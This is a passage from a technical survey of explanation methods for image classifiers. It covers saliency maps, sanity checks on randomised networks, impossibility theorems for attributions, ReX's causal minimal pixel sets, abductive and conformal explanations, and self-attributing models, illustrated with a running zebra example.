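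| Method | ResNet50, probability | ResNet50, accuracy | Inception, probability | Inception, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.749 | 0.728 | 0.720 | 0.727 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.760 | 0.727 | 0.703 | 0.724 |
| Integrated gradients, black and white | 0.575 | 0.579 | 0.601 | 0.634 |
| Plain gradient | 0.521 | 0.532 | 0.480 | 0.543 |
| Edge detector | 0.473 | 0.552 | 0.403 | 0.514 |
| Random order | 0.445 | 0.473 | 0.278 | 0.401 |

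XRAI does far better than the pixel attributions it is made from, but hardly better than Grad-CAM. Some of the gain over pixel methods may come from measuring file size, because scattered sharp dots on a blurred picture compress badly. Kapishnikov and colleagues chose file size over area because area penalises connected regions. Their comparison doesn't include a random ranking of XRAI's segments, which would have shown how much the segments contribute by themselves. XRAI's lead over Grad-CAM was clearer on agreement with human outlines, with an area under the curve of 0.836 against 0.742.

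People can misread the maps. *Predicting and Explaining Mobile UI Tappability with Vision Modeling and Saliency Analysis* (2022) used XRAI to explain why a network predicted that users would see a button on an app screen as tappable. The highlighted text near a button was often not tappable itself, but removing it would probably have changed the prediction for the button. According to the paper, the maps also take practice to read, and their values cannot be compared between screens.

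### Why pooling steadies a noisy map

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use regions more simply in *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks*. They compute an ordinary gradient map, divide the picture into superpixels, and replace each pixel's value in the map with the average for its superpixel.

Averaging the slopes within a group helps because their noise partly cancels. If each pixel's slope is a shared signal plus independent noise, averaging over n pixels divides the typical size of the noise by √n. Gong and colleagues recommend 1,000 to 2,000 groups per ImageNet photograph. With 2,000 groups in a picture of 50,176 pixels, each group has about 25 pixels on average, so the noise would shrink to about a fifth.

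They also prove an exact result that doesn't require independence. Call the error the difference between the trained network's map and the map of an ideal network with unlimited training data. Pooling reduces the total squared error by

the sum over all groups of (group size × variance of the error within the group).

If two pixels in a group have errors of +2 and −2, pooling averages the errors to zero, and the squared error falls from 8 to 0. If both errors are +2, pooling changes nothing. The proof also pools the ideal map over the same groups, so pooling can never increase the error, even if the groups are random. The proof therefore cannot show that superpixels are the right groups.

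In their measurements on 200 ImageNet photographs, pooling plain gradients over superpixels raised the insertion score from 54.2% to 62.9% and barely changed the deletion score (from 14.0% to 13.8%, where lower is better). Pooling over the same number of random groups gave an insertion score of 42.9% and a deletion score of 23.0%, so it matters which pixels are grouped together. For integrated gradients, however, pooling over superpixels worsened the deletion score from 11.3% to 13.4%.

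Gong and colleagues measured stability by comparing the maps of two separately trained networks for the same picture. The pooled maps were much more alike than the pixel maps, and more alike than those of LIME and XRAI. This is useful to a scientist who wants to learn what in an eye scan indicates anaemia, whichever network is used. Someone debugging one network wants to see its peculiarities, and Gong and colleagues accept that differences between networks may be less of a problem in that case. A method can also easily be stable in this sense without explaining anything. An edge detector produces identical maps for any two networks because its output depends only on the picture.

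### Maps of networks with random weights

Adebayo and colleagues designed two tests to catch explanations that behave like edge detectors. The parameter test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, either cumulatively from the output layer down to the input or a single layer at a time. In the data test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network did no better than guessing on new pictures. If the map of a picture hardly changes in either test, it cannot show what the network has learned.

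"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" (2018) ran the parameter test on Inception v3, a large ImageNet network, and both tests on small networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially when layers were randomised. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, gave almost the same map whichever layers were random, even when all of them were. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by Grad-CAM's.

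Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. Its map still showed a recognisable outline of a bird after several blocks of Inception v3 had been given random weights. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high when the signs of the attributions were ignored, but with the signs included it dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. This happens because the formula multiplies slopes by each pixel's distance from the baseline, so pixels far from the baseline tend to get large values, positive or negative, whatever the weights are. The input image therefore remains visible in the map, and a person could mistake it for an explanation.

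Kapishnikov and colleagues argue that XRAI passes tests on randomised models because it uses integrated gradients, which depend on the network. They show one handwritten digit for which the black-and-white version of integrated gradients gives scattered attributions after training on random labels, and attributions on the digit after training on correct ones. This example does not test XRAI's own output. XRAI's segments come from the picture alone, so even a random network would produce crisp regions that follow the outlines of objects, and only the order of the regions could show that the network was random.

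### What passing and failing mean

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result depends on the test images. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so if a random network responds to the digit at all, its map will highlight the digit, as will a correct map of the trained network. The two maps can therefore look alike even when the method works properly. ImageNet photographs may have the same problem, because each has one centred object.

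They therefore made tasks in which the correct saliency map was known and differed from a random network's. In one, they placed two small photographs side by side. One came from five classes that determined the label, such as "espresso", and the other from five classes that didn't matter, such as "baboon". They trained a ResNet18 to about 77% accuracy. With both plain gradients and guided backpropagation, its maps highlighted only the photograph that determined the label, whereas a random network's maps highlighted both. In another task, a network had to tell whether a digit's bottom half was missing, and guided backpropagation's maps for the trained and random networks again differed clearly.

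Yona and Greenfeld's evidence consists of example maps rather than scores, but a few clear examples are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation always ignores the network. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) draws the same conclusion from their work. This doesn't make guided backpropagation useful for explaining Inception v3 on ordinary photographs. If the trained and random networks give the same map there, the map is uninformative, whatever the cause. Yona and Greenfeld still require an explanation to depend on the model, but they worry that the test, when done carefully, is too easy to pass to separate good methods from bad ones.

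Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a contradiction between two tests. When they randomised the network, guided backpropagation did worse than plain gradients and integrated gradients. It did clearly better than both when they replaced patches of the picture with blurred copies and checked whether the attributions predicted the effect on the output. They give two reasons for the contradiction.

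One is that noise passes. The usual comparison, the structural similarity index (SSIM), contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps in a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two unrelated maps have a covariance of about zero, which makes the factor tiny. A method that returned fresh random numbers each time would therefore get an almost perfect result. Plain gradients are noisy in deep networks, and this may account for some of their success in the test.

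The other reason is that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers unchanged. If these layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, nothing built on top of them can, so a faithful map has to leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues kept the lower layers of a VGG-16 network and randomised the rest, and many of the same outlines and blank areas remained. In a ResNet, part of the signal also skips each layer. Randomising one layer of a ResNet-34 left its 1,000 class scores strongly correlated with the original ones, so the explanation should have stayed similar too.

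This explains why a good map might change only partly, but not why guided backpropagation's maps stayed almost the same when every layer was random. The failure that Adebayo and colleagues found is therefore still evidence against that method, but small differences between methods are not evidence for or against any of them. A map that stays almost the same when all layers are randomised is suspect for that network and those pictures, while a change in the map shows only that it is not an edge detector.

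Researchers still conclude more than that when a method passes the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a new type of vision transformer and found a low similarity between the maps before and after randomisation. The paper took this to suggest that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses, although random noise would also have passed.

### Small changes to the input

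A map can also change when it shouldn't. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, cite a finding by Ghorbani and colleagues that changes to the input too small to see can drastically alter gradient-based explanations without changing the prediction.

This is possible because a function can be almost straight and still have a wildly varying slope. Take

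f(x) = x + 0.001 × sin(1000x).

The wave changes the score by at most 0.001, but the slope is 1 + cos(1000x), which swings between 0 and 2. Shifting x by about 0.003 can take the slope from one extreme to the other. Integrated gradients averages over many of these swings, which removes some of the instability, but Myana and colleagues report that substantial noise remains in its maps.

Their method, ERIG, follows the same path and divides each small rise in the score among the pixels. Pixel i gets the fraction

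wᵢ = exp(gᵢ² / τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ² / τ),

where gᵢ is its slope at that point and τ, the temperature, is a setting. For two pixels with slopes of 2 and 1, the fractions are 0.95 and 0.05 at τ = 1, 0.73 and 0.27 at τ = 3, and 0.52 and 0.48 at τ = 30. Myana and colleagues prove a bound on how much a small input change can alter the attributions. The part of the bound that comes from changes in the fractions shrinks in proportion to 1/τ.

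In the reported tests, ERIG's attributions were on average about 47 times as stable as those of the next-best method across eleven networks, and up to about 10,000 times as stable as those of integrated gradients. The tests used random subsets of the ImageNet validation photographs and of a collection of pet photographs. Random sampling protects against hand-picked examples, but the tests covered only ordinary photographs from these two collections.

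A larger concern is that increasing τ makes the map more stable by pushing every pixel's fraction towards the same value, which eventually makes the map uninformative. Myana and colleagues could not derive the best τ from their theorem, so they chose it by experiment and found that 3 worked for several networks. At that setting the map still ranked pixels well, with insertion and deletion results about level with the strongest competitor's (an average lead of 0.44%).

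ERIG also cannot show that the fence counts against "zebra" in the zebra classifier, because its fractions are never negative and the zebra's score rises along the whole path. The classifier's slopes are small, so at τ = 3 ERIG gives the head, body and grass about 0.20 each and the fence 0.19. A lower τ would separate the regions better, but the fence's number would remain positive.

### A limit on complete and linear attributions

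Even a stable attribution that depends on the network may not answer the user's question. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) mention an analysis of clinical trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's outcome. They prove that such conclusions do not follow in general.

Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions sum to the model's score for the input minus its score for the baseline, as the Shapley value's efficiency axiom requires. If there are several baselines, their scores are averaged. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, every feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

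The theorem also needs two assumptions. First, the baseline must include values outside the range of changes in question. A black baseline usually does if the question is about slightly brightening a grey pixel. Second, the set of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size can do this.

Suppose a user applies a rule to the attribution to decide between two answers, such as "raising this feature raises the score" and "raising it lowers the score". For each answer, take the model for which that answer is true but the rule is least likely to choose it. By the theorem, the probabilities of choosing correctly on these two models add up to at most 1. A coin toss reaches this bound without using the attribution, since it is correct with probability 0.5 on each model.

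The proof constructs models that behave differently near the input and have the same attribution. With one feature, an input of 1 and a baseline of 0, it looks like this:

| Score around x = 1 | Score at x = 1 | Score at x = 0 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| rises | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| falls | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| stays level | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

Completeness requires the attribution to equal the difference between the scores at 1 and 0. The score's behaviour near 1 doesn't limit its value at 0, because the model can change slope in between. A feature can therefore get an attribution of 0 whether the score is rising or falling near 1, and it can get 0.8 even if it has no local effect. Linearity extends this to many features, since a model can be a sum of such functions, one per feature.

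Grouping the features doesn't avoid the problem. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a version of the result for any set of features that change together, if the models can have enough linear pieces. XRAI is affected too, because it ranks regions using the picture and its integrated gradients. It therefore gives the same regions for two networks with the same integrated gradients on a picture, however differently they respond to changes in that picture.

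The theorem does not rule out every use of attributions. If the model is known to be linear, the attributions reveal its behaviour. For sufficiently small changes to the input, the plain gradient gives the correct effect, while SHAP and integrated gradients may not because they involve a distant baseline. The attributions also keep their defined meaning as shares of the difference from the baseline. Finally, the theorem concerns the worst case, so networks trained on real data may be better behaved.

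Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They tested how well attributions predict whether raising or lowering a feature by up to 10% of its range would increase the output, and whether the output is unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image tests used single pixels, which rarely matter by themselves, so they don't show how well attributions of whole regions would do.

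Their alternative is to state the question precisely and then put it to the model directly. To find out whether a feature has any effect within some range, one tries n random values in that range and checks whether the output changes. If the feature has no effect, this never raises a false alarm. If it can change the output by at least ε, the probability of noticing is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

where δ is the width of the range and L is the steepest slope the model can have. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs detect the effect of a single pixel with a probability of 92%. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features. For a watermark of ten pixels that can all vary independently, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs.

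Grouping pixels can reduce the number of classifier runs if the question is about the group as a whole. To find out whether the whole watermark affects the prediction, someone can cover it and run the classifier once more, without testing every combination of its ten pixels. They can then repeat this with a few different baselines in case the covering itself has an effect.

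## ReX and the smallest set of pixels that is enough

Testing whether a group of pixels is enough for a prediction takes only one run of the classifier, with everything else covered, but finding a small group that passes is hard because there are so many candidates. ReX, a tool described in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), searches for such a group. It needs only the predicted class for each edited picture, not gradients or a segmentation algorithm. For one photograph of a ladybird, it found a sufficient group covering less than 1% of the image.

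### A causal definition

Chockler and colleagues define an explanation as a group of pixels that meets two conditions:

- With every other pixel set to the baseline, the classifier still gives the original prediction.
- No smaller group inside it passes the same test.

For the zebra classifier, the only such group is the head and body. The definition comes from the theory of actual causality, which specifies when one particular event caused another. Here the possible causes are the values in the mask, and the outcome is whether the prediction matches the original. Chockler and colleagues prove that a group meets the definition exactly when covering its pixels is an actual cause of the blank picture getting a different prediction. If the blank picture already gets the original prediction, the only explanation is the empty group.

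The proof treats the mask's values as independent, so covering one pixel leaves the others unchanged. This is reasonable for images, because a person who walks in front of a bus hides part of it without altering the rest of the photograph.

A group can be minimal without being the smallest possible. A picture may have one minimal sufficient group of 500 pixels and another of 2,000 elsewhere. Even checking that a given group is minimal can be hard, since a group of 20 pixels contains more than a million smaller groups. Chockler and colleagues prove that this check is co-NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

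### How ReX searches

ReX first cuts the picture at random into four rectangles. There are 15 combinations with at least one part visible, including the whole picture, which is already classified, so testing them all takes 14 new runs of the classifier. Each part then gets a responsibility, which is 1 divided by the number of parts in the smallest minimal sufficient group that contains it. A part in no such group gets 0. In *You Only Explain Once*, Kelly, Chockler and colleagues (2023) give the example of a part that is sufficient alone, which has responsibility 1, and a set of five parts that are all needed, which have responsibility 1/5 each.

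Suppose the first cut happens to produce the zebra picture's four regions. The head and body get 1/2 each, and the grass and fence get 0. (The pseudocode in the 2026 paper uses another formula, 1/(k + 1), where k counts covered parts. Together with the accompanying text, it would give 1 to the head, the body and the grass. The paper's definition and its worked example both use the size of the group.)

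ReX then refines the responsible parts. It cuts the head into four smaller rectangles and tests their combinations while the body stays visible, then cuts the body while the head stays visible. h-Shap instead hides the body while dividing the head, and so misses both. ReX stops cutting when a part has fewer than 10 pixels or when all four parts have the same responsibility. If the decisive region lies at the centre of the picture, the first four parts may all be equally responsible, and ReX starts again with a different cut.

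A single series of cuts gives a blocky map that depends on where the cuts fall, so ReX repeats the process from 20 random starting cuts by default. It divides each part's responsibility equally among its pixels and averages the maps from all the rounds. In a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of it, one round gave a crude map, but after 100 rounds most of the responsibility was around the rear tyre.

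To extract the explanation, ReX starts from a blank picture and uncovers pixels in order of responsibility until the classifier gives its original prediction again. The uncovered pixels are therefore sufficient, but they may not be minimal, because the ranking depends on the random cuts and ReX refines only the parts that matter at the coarser level, by default only those in the smallest sufficient combination. ReX also never removes a pixel after adding it. If the ranking were head, grass, body, ReX would stop with all three uncovered, although the classifier doesn't need the grass.

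The number of classifier runs is at most of the order of

2ˢ × n × N,

where s is the number of parts per cut, n the number of pixels and N the number of starting cuts. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels and the default settings, this is about 16 million. In practice, ReX took about six seconds per picture, including the extraction, so it must have used far fewer runs.

### How small the groups are

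Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with other methods by applying the same extraction step to every method's ranking. The table shows the average share of an ImageNet photograph needed to restore the prediction, for three networks from before 2025.

| Ranking | ResNet50 | ViT | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 16.9% | 2.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 62.8% | 3.4% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 22.5% | 4.9% |
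| RISE | 10.3% | 33.6% | 6.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 40.6% | 47.1% | 34.1% |

ReX has the smallest groups throughout, which is what it searches for. It also had the best insertion score on ResNet50 and ConvNeXt, but LIME did better on ViT (0.726 against 0.687). In a separate test on ResNet50, Chockler and colleagues pasted patches onto photographs without changing the predictions. On average, 97% of a ReX group lay outside the patch, compared with 89% for LIME. But avoiding most of the patch is fairly easy, since KernelSHAP reached 92% with a ranking that looks close to random, judging by its almost equal insertion and deletion scores.

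ReX did much worse than some gradient methods on deletion. On ResNet50 it scored 0.340, against 0.098 for GradientSHAP, where lower is better. Chockler and colleagues reply that deletion is a poor measure when a picture contains several sufficient groups. In a photograph of a starfish, the ReX map had four separate peaks, each leading to a different sufficient group, and the prediction did not change until most of them were removed.

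This explains the poor score, but deletion is still useful. Changing the prediction requires damaging all four groups, and a ranking designed to find one sufficient group quickly may not damage them all quickly. A poor deletion score is a reason not to use the ReX ranking as a guide to what is necessary for the prediction.

### Enough whatever the other features are

ReX tests sufficiency against one baseline. Researchers who use formal logic work with the stricter sense, in which the prediction must hold whatever values the other features take. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, called the minimal groups that meet this requirement prime implicant explanations, after the logical term for a set of conditions that guarantees a result and contains no unnecessary condition. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *Abduction-Based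 Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, computed such groups with automated reasoning software. Researchers now usually call them abductive explanations.

For the zebra classifier, ReX's definition gives the head and body, and the abductive definition adds the grass, because the fence may be visible. The same three regions also follow from contrastive explanations, which *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* (Béjar, Morgado and colleagues, 2023) defines as minimal groups of features that can change the prediction if they are free to vary. The head, the body and the grass are each such a group. Every abductive explanation is a minimal set that includes at least one feature from each contrastive explanation, so here it must include all three regions.

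The two definitions are also hard to compute for different reasons. Under the abductive definition, adding features to a sufficient group always leaves it sufficient, so we can start with all the features, try to drop each one once, and end with a minimal group. This takes few checks, but each check has to cover every possible value of the dropped features. Under ReX's definition, each check is one run of the classifier, but trying to drop each region once may not be enough. Suppose we start from the full zebra picture and try to drop the head, body, grass and fence in that order. The grass has to stay because the fence is still visible, but the fence can then be dropped. This leaves the head, body and grass, and we would have to try the grass again to find that it can be dropped too.

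Kelly and Chockler prove that causal and abductive explanations are equivalent, but only if the causal definition also covers every possible value of the pixels outside the explanation. ReX's ordinary output isn't guaranteed to hold for all those values. They also consider existing logical methods unsuitable for image classifiers, because these methods are efficient only for restricted classifiers, such as linear or monotonic ones. A monotonic classifier never loses a prediction when more of the original picture becomes visible, and their ladybug example shows that ResNet50 is not monotonic.

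The abductive definition may also be too strict for images. Each region in the four-region example is either visible or covered, but in a real photograph the pixels outside a group could be anything, including a large, clear picture of an elephant. A group that guarantees "zebra" whatever the other pixels are would therefore probably have to include most of the image.

### Enough with high probability

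Anchors, a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Anchors: High-Precision Model-Agnostic Explanations* (2018), lies between these two definitions. It keeps a group of features fixed, varies the others at random and measures the group's precision, which is how often the prediction stays the same. For images, the features are superpixels, and the method replaces those that are not fixed with parts of other photographs. Anchors looks for groups whose precision is above a threshold, typically 95%, and among these prefers the group that applies to the most inputs.

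In the zebra picture, we can calculate the precision exactly if each region outside the group is visible half the time.

| Group kept | Sufficient on a blank picture | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| none | no | 3/16 |
| A (head) | no | 3/8 |
| A, B (head, body) | yes | 3/4 |
| A, B, D (with fence) | no | 1/2 |
| A, B, C (with grass) | yes | 1 |

At a threshold of 70%, the head and body are enough. At 95%, the group must also include the grass, which makes it the same as the abductive explanation. Anchors estimates the precision from samples, so it can accept a group that fails in rare cases. The precision also depends on how the other features vary. If the fence were visible in only 2% of the samples and the grass still in half, the head and body would have a precision of about 99%.

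Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues studied the underlying problem in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions* (2021). For inputs made of zeros and ones, they call a group S δ-relevant if

P(f(y) = f(x) when y agrees with x on S) ≥ δ,

where x is the original input and the features of y outside S are random, with 0 and 1 equally likely. With δ = 1, this is strict sufficiency. The table above gives the same probabilities, so the head and body are δ-relevant for any δ up to 0.75.

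They proved that deciding whether a δ-relevant group of at most k features exists is complete for the complexity class NP^PP. Roughly, this means one has to search through the possible groups and, for each, count how many possible inputs keep the prediction. The counting becomes easier if one only has to distinguish groups clearly above the threshold from groups clearly below it, because sampling is then enough. About 740 random inputs are enough to estimate a probability to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

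Even then, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a group within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest in size, where d is the number of features and α is any positive number. Returning every feature already guarantees a factor of d, so this result rules out any useful guarantee for classifiers in general. Methods may still do well on particular networks and photographs.

Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) had already proposed such a method in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*. The rate is the amount of the input that one keeps, and the distortion is the expected squared change in the score when the rest is random. Keeping the zebra's head and body gives a distortion of 0.035, and adding the grass reduces it to 0.005. To avoid searching through separate groups, they give each feature a weight s between 0 and 1 and minimise

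distortion + λ × Σs,

where λ is the price of keeping a feature, as in the optimised masks of Fong and Vedaldi. Averaging over thousands of random inputs at every step would be slow. They instead approximate the values in each layer of the network by a normal distribution and calculate how its mean and variance pass to the next layer. The result is a heatmap without a guarantee, because the approximation may be wrong and the optimisation may stop at a poor solution.

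### What a conformal guarantee covers

Alkhatib and Lowry (2025), in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, also attach a probability to sufficiency, but they vary the picture instead of the hidden features. Their method starts from any attribution map. For each picture in a calibration set, it finds the highest attribution threshold at which the pixels above the threshold, placed on a baseline background, still produce the original prediction. If the user wants 95% confidence, it then chooses one threshold low enough for about 95% of these pictures and applies it to new ones. Another version keeps or drops whole superpixels.

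The theorem assumes that the calibration pictures and the new picture are independent draws from the same source. Then the probability of leaving out a feature that the prediction needs is at most ε, which the user chooses. This bound is an average over many pictures, so a 95% guarantee may not hold for a particular class or an unusual photograph. The theorem also covers only one fixed baseline, although the abstract describes the prediction as preserved "regardless of the information carried by the excluded features". It doesn't guarantee a small group either, since keeping the whole picture would satisfy the bound.

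A selection can also include all the needed features and still change the prediction. Suppose a map ranks the zebra's regions in the order head, body, fence, grass. The highest threshold that works keeps the head and body. A lower threshold, chosen to suit other pictures, may add the fence, which lowers the score to 0.5 and changes the prediction. The conformal argument alone therefore guarantees only that the selection contains a sufficient group. The selection itself is guaranteed to be sufficient only if a sufficient group stays sufficient when pixels are added.

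The formula for the threshold can also fall slightly short of the promised success rate. With 99 calibration pictures and ε = 0.05, it can give a threshold that works for only 94 of them. The usual conformal calculation then gives a rate of 94 out of 100, not the promised 95%. The shortfall shrinks as the calibration set grows.

Alkhatib and Lowry tested five attribution methods on six image datasets with ResNet50 networks. FastSHAP, which trains a second network to predict Shapley values, generally needed the smallest regions. Superpixels gave smaller regions than single pixels did at high confidence levels, and they preserved a share of predictions closer to the chosen level.

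### Sufficient, necessary and complete groups

In 2025 Kelly and Chockler extended ReX to find complete explanations, which are both sufficient and necessary. Their algorithm uncovers pixels in order of responsibility on a blank picture and covers the same pixels in the original. It stops when the classifier gives the partly uncovered picture the original prediction, with at least a chosen fraction δ of the original confidence, and gives the partly covered picture a different prediction.

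The zebra's head and body are a complete explanation if no particular confidence is required. They score 0.6 alone, and the picture without them scores 0.2. If the score must be at least the original 0.8, the explanation also needs the grass, which raises the score to 0.9. Matching 0.8 exactly requires the fence as well, which brings the score back down. Kelly and Chockler call the pixels that bring the confidence to its original value adjustment pixels. In their photograph of a washbasin, matching the original confidence took 82% of the image. When they covered the complete explanation, the network classified the rest as "toilet seat".

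Across three networks and three datasets, ReX needed on average about 4% of the image to restore the original label, but about 53% to match the original confidence. With LIME's ranking, the figures were 14% and 54%, so the methods differ much more in how much of the image they need for the label than for the confidence. The classifier may still have used the rest of the image even when 4% was enough to restore the label.

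Covering a complete explanation and classifying the rest of the picture can also be informative. In one picture of a colobus monkey, covering the muzzle changed ResNet50's prediction to "guenon", another kind of monkey. Apparently, the rest of the picture was enough for ResNet50 to predict some kind of monkey, and the muzzle determined which kind.

### Several answers for one picture

Each of the four starfish groups restores the prediction, and the definition doesn't favor any of them. ReX returns the group it reaches first in its ranking, but it can search the other peaks of the map for more groups. Abductive explanations are not unique either. If a classifier predicts "seal" whenever at least one of two seals is visible, each seal is a separate abductive explanation.

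The order of the search can decide which group a user sees. In 2023, Kelly and colleagues adapted ReX to object detectors, which find and label several objects in one picture. Their version discarded all other parts as soon as one combination was enough, so it explained ten objects for the YOLO detector with about 271 queries instead of 2,071. This is also why its explanation for one person was a foot, although the whole body was in the picture. The foot was sufficient, but the result doesn't show that the detector relied on it more than on the face.

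The same problem complicates comparisons between networks. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) used ReX to find one minimal group of pixels in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs for each of 15 networks, with weights from February 2024.

| Architecture, three networks each | Average size of the group | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| EVA | 5.4–7.0% | 89% |
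| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.0–8.1% | 88–89% |
| ViT | 9.9–15.6% | 87–90% |
| ResNet-152 | 13.4–14.4% | 83–84% |
| Inception | 23.0–25.0% | 80–84% |

Kelly and colleagues suggest that the large networks' very small groups may be a sign of overfitting. They also note that a small group can be enough only if the network can classify a mostly blank picture, so the sizes may instead reflect how well each network copes with masking. Architecture alone doesn't determine group size. ResNet50 needed only 3.3% of the pixels in Chockler and colleagues' tests, about a quarter of what the ResNet-152 networks needed here.

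The groups also overlapped little. For the best network of each architecture, the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, averaged between 0.14 and 0.30. The overlap is low partly because the groups differ in size. Even if a group covering 5.4% of the picture lay entirely inside one covering 23%, the coefficient would be only 0.38. It may also be low because only one group per network was compared. Two networks could both accept any arm of the starfish, and ReX might still report a different arm for each. Showing that the networks use different evidence would require testing each network on the other's group.

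After allowing for differences between the networks, groups for wrong predictions were larger than groups for correct ones by an average of 2.6% of the image. Kelly and colleagues propose using group size as a warning sign that a prediction may be wrong. The effect is statistically clear but small compared with the differences between networks, so it would probably be a weak warning for any single picture.

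### From sufficient pixels to altered scans

A sufficient group is less useful when a classifier predicts that something is absent. If a network predicts "no tumour" for a brain scan, a small patch that preserves that prediction doesn't help a doctor understand why. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, September 2026) therefore uses ReX to find a small change that would make the network predict disease.

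The method takes a healthy picture, finds the most similar picture that the network classifies as diseased, and looks up that picture's precomputed ReX explanation. It places a small rectangle in the healthy picture, centred where the explanation lies in the diseased one. It then moves the brightness or colour values inside the rectangle step by step towards values from the explanation, running the network after each step. If the prediction doesn't change, it tries a larger rectangle. A doctor can also choose where to place the rectangle.

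Kelly and colleagues tested this on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions that the networks had classified as healthy, some of them wrongly. They used LPIPS, which approximates how different two pictures look to people, to measure the distance between each altered picture and the original. With complete explanations, the method changed the prediction for 85% of the brain scans within a distance of 0.25, and for 67% of the skin photographs within 0.48. At these distances, it did better than two methods that generate new pictures with a neural network. When larger changes to the skin photographs were allowed, the generative methods succeeded more often, but they altered much more of the picture.

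The method uses the pixel values from the ReX explanation but discards their arrangement, so it can show that the network responds to a brighter patch but not that it recognises the shape of a tumour. The study also doesn't compare these values with values from a random part of the diseased picture, so it doesn't show how much the explanation contributes. Kelly and colleagues intend the altered pictures for checking the network and don't claim that they look like real disease. They haven't yet tested whether doctors find the pictures useful.

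## Sum-of-Parts and groups the classifier learns

ReX and the other methods described so far start from a trained classifier and try to find the groups of features it relied on. Another approach is to build a classifier that scores each group separately and adds the scores to make its prediction. The groups and their scores are then part of the calculation, so nobody has to estimate them afterwards.

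You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, call such a classifier a self-attributing neural network. Its score for a class is

f(x) = θ₁ × h(x with only G₁ visible) + … + θₘ × h(x with only Gₘ visible),

where G₁ to Gₘ are groups of features, h scores one group at a time, and the θs are weights, which may depend on the whole input.

### Small patches and short snippets

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced BagNet, an early example for images. BagNet is a ResNet-50 altered to score small square patches separately and average the scores. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, its top five answers included the correct class for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs.

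Because the result is an average, a patch contributes the same amount whatever the rest of the picture shows. This makes mistakes easy to trace. BagNet often recognised a tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people in the photographs hold the fish up. But it also means that five loose wheels would give BagNet more evidence for "bike" than a whole bicycle would. Nor could BagNet reproduce the zebra score, 0.6 of which depends on the head and body together, unless a single patch covered both.

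Brendel and Bethge also tested how closely ordinary networks of the time matched this behavior by covering patches one at a time and then all at once. In VGG-16, parts more than 30 pixels apart hardly interacted. Deeper and more accurate networks had stronger interactions, so a sum over small patches describes them less well.

For text, *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain et al., 2020) proposed FRESH, which uses three models. One scores the words by importance, another uses those scores to extract a snippet, and a third, trained only on snippets, makes the prediction. The importance scores can come from any method and need not be faithful. The snippet is still called "faithful by construction" because it is the only text the final classifier receives. However, FRESH uses a single group, so it does not divide the credit between several passages.

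### What single features cannot express

You and colleagues measure how well fixed contributions predict the effect of masks. If only the features in a set S are visible,

insertion error = |score with S visible − score of the blank input − total contribution of the groups that lie entirely inside S|.

For the zebra classifier, the groups {A, B}, {C} and {D} with contributions of 0.6, 0.3 and −0.1 have an error of 0 on all sixteen masks. No set of contributions from single regions can reach zero error on all of them. The table shows three ways to credit the head and body, with the grass and fence hidden.

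| Credit for head and body | Error, head only | Error, body only | Error, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.6 and 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

If we credit the head with 0.3, its Shapley share, we are off by 0.3 when only the head is visible, because the score is then 0. Choosing other numbers changes which masks have errors, but the total error is always at least 0.6.

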